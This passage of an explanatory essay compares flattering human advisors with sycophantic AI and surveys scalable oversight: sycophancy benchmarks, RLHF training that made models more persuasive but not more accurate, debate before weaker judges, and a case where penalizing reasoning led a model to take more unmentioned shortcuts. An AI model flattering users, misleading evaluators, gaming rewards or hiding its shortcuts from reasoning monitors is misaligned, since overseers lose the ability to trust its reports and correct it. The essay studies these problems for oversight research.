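| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include between 2% and 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 verdicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

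When models that show their reasoning collapsed, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50–89% of the cases that Tang and colleagues analysed. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek called agreement a lie in its reasoning but agreed anyway in its reply. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but ignorance is an unlikely explanation when the reasoning contains the correct position.

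Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude, which show a sycophancy rate of 18% in conversations where users pushed back and 9% in others. A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each test with a control in which only the user's line differs. It covers eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra.

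Conlon and Schwardmann tested the widest range of models, sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 others, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. By this measure, there was no significant trend in sycophancy after 2024.

### Training changes that reduce sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured rates of inappropriate agreement without a profile that ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the 14 models. Developers can evidently reduce some kinds of sycophancy a lot, but they seldom publish enough to show which changes reduced it.

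Developers can add training examples in which agreeing with the user doesn't help. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google generated questions where the user's opinion had nothing to do with whether a claim was true, and trained models to give the correct answer. The models became less sycophantic. This method works best for claims whose truth the developer already knows, and it may not teach a model to criticize a user's bad behaviour or weak essay.

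Developers can also change what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more varied judges and checking that the data don't reward agreement with false claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a limit that stops agreement from rising during preference training while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. This limit would not remove sycophancy the model already had, such as the kind Perez and colleagues found.

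Other training goals can work against these remedies. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but Ye and colleagues reported that the model still scored as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's questions about personal advice. Models seem to need separate training to resist false claims and to decline to take a user's side.

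More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of a small open model, Olmo 3, one of which reasons at length before answering. The two gave in to false claims about equally often, but the reasoning version gave in to stereotypes more often (62% against 44%).

Developers can hide a user's views from an assistant more easily than most rulers can hide theirs from advisors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile when a question calls for a factual answer. This won't hide an opinion the user states in the question, and it won't remove the incentive, in Cheng and Reshidi's model, to avoid checks.

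## Overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers

Someone who argues with a chatbot about traffic lights can look up the answer, but a manager who can't program has no similar way to check the software an AI assistant writes for the company. Developers now train models on work that few people can judge. *Scalable oversight* means methods that are supposed to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems.

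The overseer corresponds to the ruler, or principal, and the model to the advisor. Training serves as the reward, and so does deployment, since developers release the models whose answers they like.

The premises about what a ruler knows also apply to the overseer of an AI model. The overseer can't observe the model's accuracy directly, has to reward its answers anyway, and often has only their own judgement to go by. As a result, the model can get a higher reward for a convincing mistake than for a correct answer that looks wrong.

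The premises about advisors' motives apply less well to AI models, because training shapes a model's dispositions directly, whether or not the model wants a good reputation. A developer can also train a model to be candid, which a ruler can't do with a minister, but only if the developer can recognize candour well enough to reward it.

An overseer can also test a model in ways that wouldn't work on a human advisor, who would remember earlier conversations. Suppose a minister asks a model whether sanctions will succeed, first as a supporter of sanctions and then, in a new conversation, as an opponent. If the model agrees with the minister both times, at least one answer came from the minister's opinion. If it gives the same answer both times, it probably isn't conforming, though it may still be wrong.

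Asking more copies of the model is less useful. If three independent advisors are each right 80% of the time, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. But three copies that make the same mistakes, like Goldman's disciples repeating whatever their guru believes, are still right only 80% of the time.

### When answers become more convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or merely more persuasive. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. The researchers paid people to judge the results, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

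They trained the first model twice, once with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
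|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

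Wen and colleagues tested the models trained for approval with a probe, a method that searches a model's internal activity for signs that its output is false. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. One possible reason is that the models trained for approval did not internally represent their outputs as false, so the probe had no signs to detect.

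Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the software cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, which made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never received the passages. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

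They then switched to a newer model and gave the full passages to both that model and the reward model. With these and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model is realistic because a hurried overseer can't check a long article.

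The reply is reasonable about the overseer, whose ignorance the experiment was meant to study, but less convincing about the model. The model was supposed to know more than the overseer, but it usually had no way of knowing the answer either. Such a model can get more reward only by becoming more persuasive, so the original figures for the passages are a poor guide to what happens when an ignorant overseer judges a well-informed model.

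The corrected experiment isn't a good guide to that either, because it gave the reward model the passage too. It also covered only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human judgements. In the programming task, the software cut off only about a third of the problems, so that result may hold up better. Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' ratings has already had this effect in real products.

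*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language instead of wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. An overseer who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss the paltering.

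### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable models should argue before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. Suppose a model defends its answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one step. A judge who picks a step at random finds the mistake 0.1% of the time. If the opposing model points to the false step, the judge needs to understand only that step. Lying should therefore be harder than exposing a lie, and a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

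In a debate, the opponent's job is to break the question down until the judge can follow it, whereas the main purpose of Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates is to get both sides investigated cheaply. Debate fails if a dishonest debater can construct an argument so tangled that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the false step. Researchers proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to reduce this risk.

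In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, a situation like that of a ruler who lacks the documents. It helped less when the judge could see everything, like a ruler who has the documents but can't follow them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy of that model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the gains over letting the proposer argue alone, in points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

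| Stronger model and judge | Solved by the stronger model alone | Solved by the judge alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
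| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences may be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. A more capable critic isn't enough, since the smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap in ability than the larger one but gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the successful pairs but not in the others: the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked much less once they had a critic's assessment, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, where readers couldn't test the dissenters' reasons.

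Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough for an overseer who only wants a verdict.

People can benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference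 that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The comparison with a single model also makes debate look better than it should. Carro and colleagues made the single model argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If it argued for each equally often, someone who always believed it would be right only half the time. Elasky and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting the proposer defend its own answer.

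Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test. The best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, came when the researchers combined the answers of groups of people by weighted voting.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. These judges started out knowing far more than the human participants, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and a persuasive falsehood had more room to reduce it.

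The debaters didn't know what the judge believed, so we can learn little from the experiment about a debater who could appeal to the judge's prior beliefs, as an advisor to a well-known politician can. Training could make this problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models through debate improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study they cite, debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method with an AI judge. A developer may therefore benefit from debate even if it doesn't remove the problem.

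### Debaters that give way

Debate also depends on debaters continuing to disagree when they should. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) let models discuss questions with known answers and revise their responses along the way. The researchers took the cases where the models disagreed at first and at least one was right, and counted how often the group failed to reach a unanimous correct answer.

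With two copies of Llama 3.3 and no judge, this happened in 86% of such cases on a test of common sense. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would fail only 50% of the time. The 86% includes cases in which the models still disagreed at the end, so they abandoned the correct answer less often than that. But the pair's final accuracy was 83.7%, slightly below the 85% that one copy achieved alone, so the discussion didn't help.

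Adding a third copy reduced the failures to 49%, and adding a judge to the pair reduced them to 41%. Yao and colleagues also told some models to keep the peace and others to make trouble. Without a judge, groups did worst when every model was a peacemaker and best when they mixed peacemakers and troublemakers.

Carro and colleagues found something similar when they had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In varied panels, the reverse was true. A developer who uses copies of one model for every role to save effort may lose much of the benefit of having several judges.

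Experimenters can prevent debaters from giving way by assigning them sides. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. But the judge then has to assess the arguments on their merits, as with any devil's advocate.

Weak judges may find debates too hard to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which two models work through their disagreements step by step and show the judge what they agree on. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but made those of two stronger judges 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weakest judges apparently found agreement easier to check than a sophisticated argument, but they are also the least likely to notice when the models agreed because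 one of them gave way.

### Questions with a checker

Some advice can be checked by software rather than by a human judge. In 2026, proof-checking software verified mathematical proofs that AI systems had found. Such software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody had to trust the AI system, understand its idea or ask whether it was telling people what they wanted to hear. People still had to check that the formal statement meant what they thought it meant, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof.

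Tests for computer programs are weaker checkers because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that fails on 10% of inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time, but it will pass 34, the average number for the problems Wen and colleagues used, only 3% of the time. Training can also make a model better at passing whichever tests its overseer tends to choose, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be on inputs the overseer doesn't test.

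No such checker exists for a forecast of how a war will go. An AI advisor can build a scored record faster than a human can, by answering thousands of short-term forecasting questions within months. But a good record on elections and exchange rates may not mean it can forecast a rare war. The theorems about ignorant forecasters who pass tests are also less reassuring for AI, because one protection against such forecasters was their limited computing power.

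The same difficulty affects research on oversight. To measure whether debate leads judges to the truth, researchers must already know the right answer, so the best evidence for debate comes from questions that developers can check without it. Elasky and colleagues used problems that software could mark, and they treat success in other fields as a hypothesis.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In October 2026, Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google avoids penalizing what models write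 in their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

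If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. Mentioned shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80, a drop of much less than 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the ones it mentioned. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was disappearing while it was getting worse.

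Google also looked at a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first run, although that run was small and wasn't part of any product.

The effect resembles that of a ruler punishing bad news. In both cases, the punishment discourages reports of a problem but doesn't fix it. After Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai, for example, Chinese officials had a reason to stop reporting failures, but their silence did not improve the harvest.

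The two cases work by different mechanisms. Chinese officials could see what had happened to Peng and fear the same for themselves. The penalty made reasoning that mentioned shortcuts less common without the model having to foresee punishment. The remedies therefore differ too. Mao's officials would have had to believe a promise not to punish them, but a developer can remove the penalty without convincing the model of anything. Google could also compare two training runs, whereas historians can't observe what would have happened if Peng had stayed in office in 1959.

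Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is honest. Even at the start, the model didn't mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody noticed when it was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

### AI advisors to political leaders

An AI advisor has no job, family or fortune to lose and no reason to fear prison, so it could in principle tell a ruler things no official would dare to say, such as that the army is unprepared. It may also spare the ruler the choice between loyalty and competence. Egorov and Sonin argue that an able vizier is dangerous because a rival can reward him for changing sides, but an AI system with no ambitions would have no use for the reward.

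The ruler would still have to trust whoever built and runs the system. A developer, a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal official with access could influence its advice, and a ruler who can't judge the advice can't easily detect this. Leaders who expect sabotage tend to read disagreement as disloyalty, so they could blame a machine's unwelcome answer on the people who built or run it.

Rulers might also prefer a less candid system. Weber observed that a monarch can easily replace an inconvenient official, and a model is even easier to replace. A dictator could order one trained to be loyal, and would get flattery without having to intimidate anyone. Elected leaders also have reason to be wary of candor, because they often have to defend decisions they privately doubt, and an advisor that never lies could embarrass them if journalists or opponents obtained its answers.

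A ruler can get a favourable answer without changing models. Suppose a candid model supports a plan only 20% of the time, because its answers vary with the wording of the question. A ruler who asks ten times in different ways has about an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable answer, if the answers vary independently. Asking repeatedly is a good way to detect conformity, but it also lets the ruler pick a favourable answer and tell the cabinet that the AI supports the plan. That claim may carry undeserved weight, since some participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues described even sycophantic models as objective.

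These arguments are about incentives, and there is little evidence yet of how leaders use AI advice. The best evidence from people suggests that leaders may not heed it, since the flattered chief executives whom Park and colleagues studied were slow to act on the bad news they heard. But the chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was useful despite being sycophantic, so an AI advisor might do some good without being completely candid.

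Whether an AI system tells a ruler what he wants to hear depends largely on who chooses the system and who asks the questions. A finance ministry that buys an assistant for its analysts has more reason to want accuracy than a president who buys one for himself. Officials could also put a question to several different models without revealing what the ruler thinks, and record the first answers before anyone can ask again. The ruler would then get advice that nobody had shaped to please him. He could still ignore it, and on a question such as whether to go to war, he could not check which model was right.
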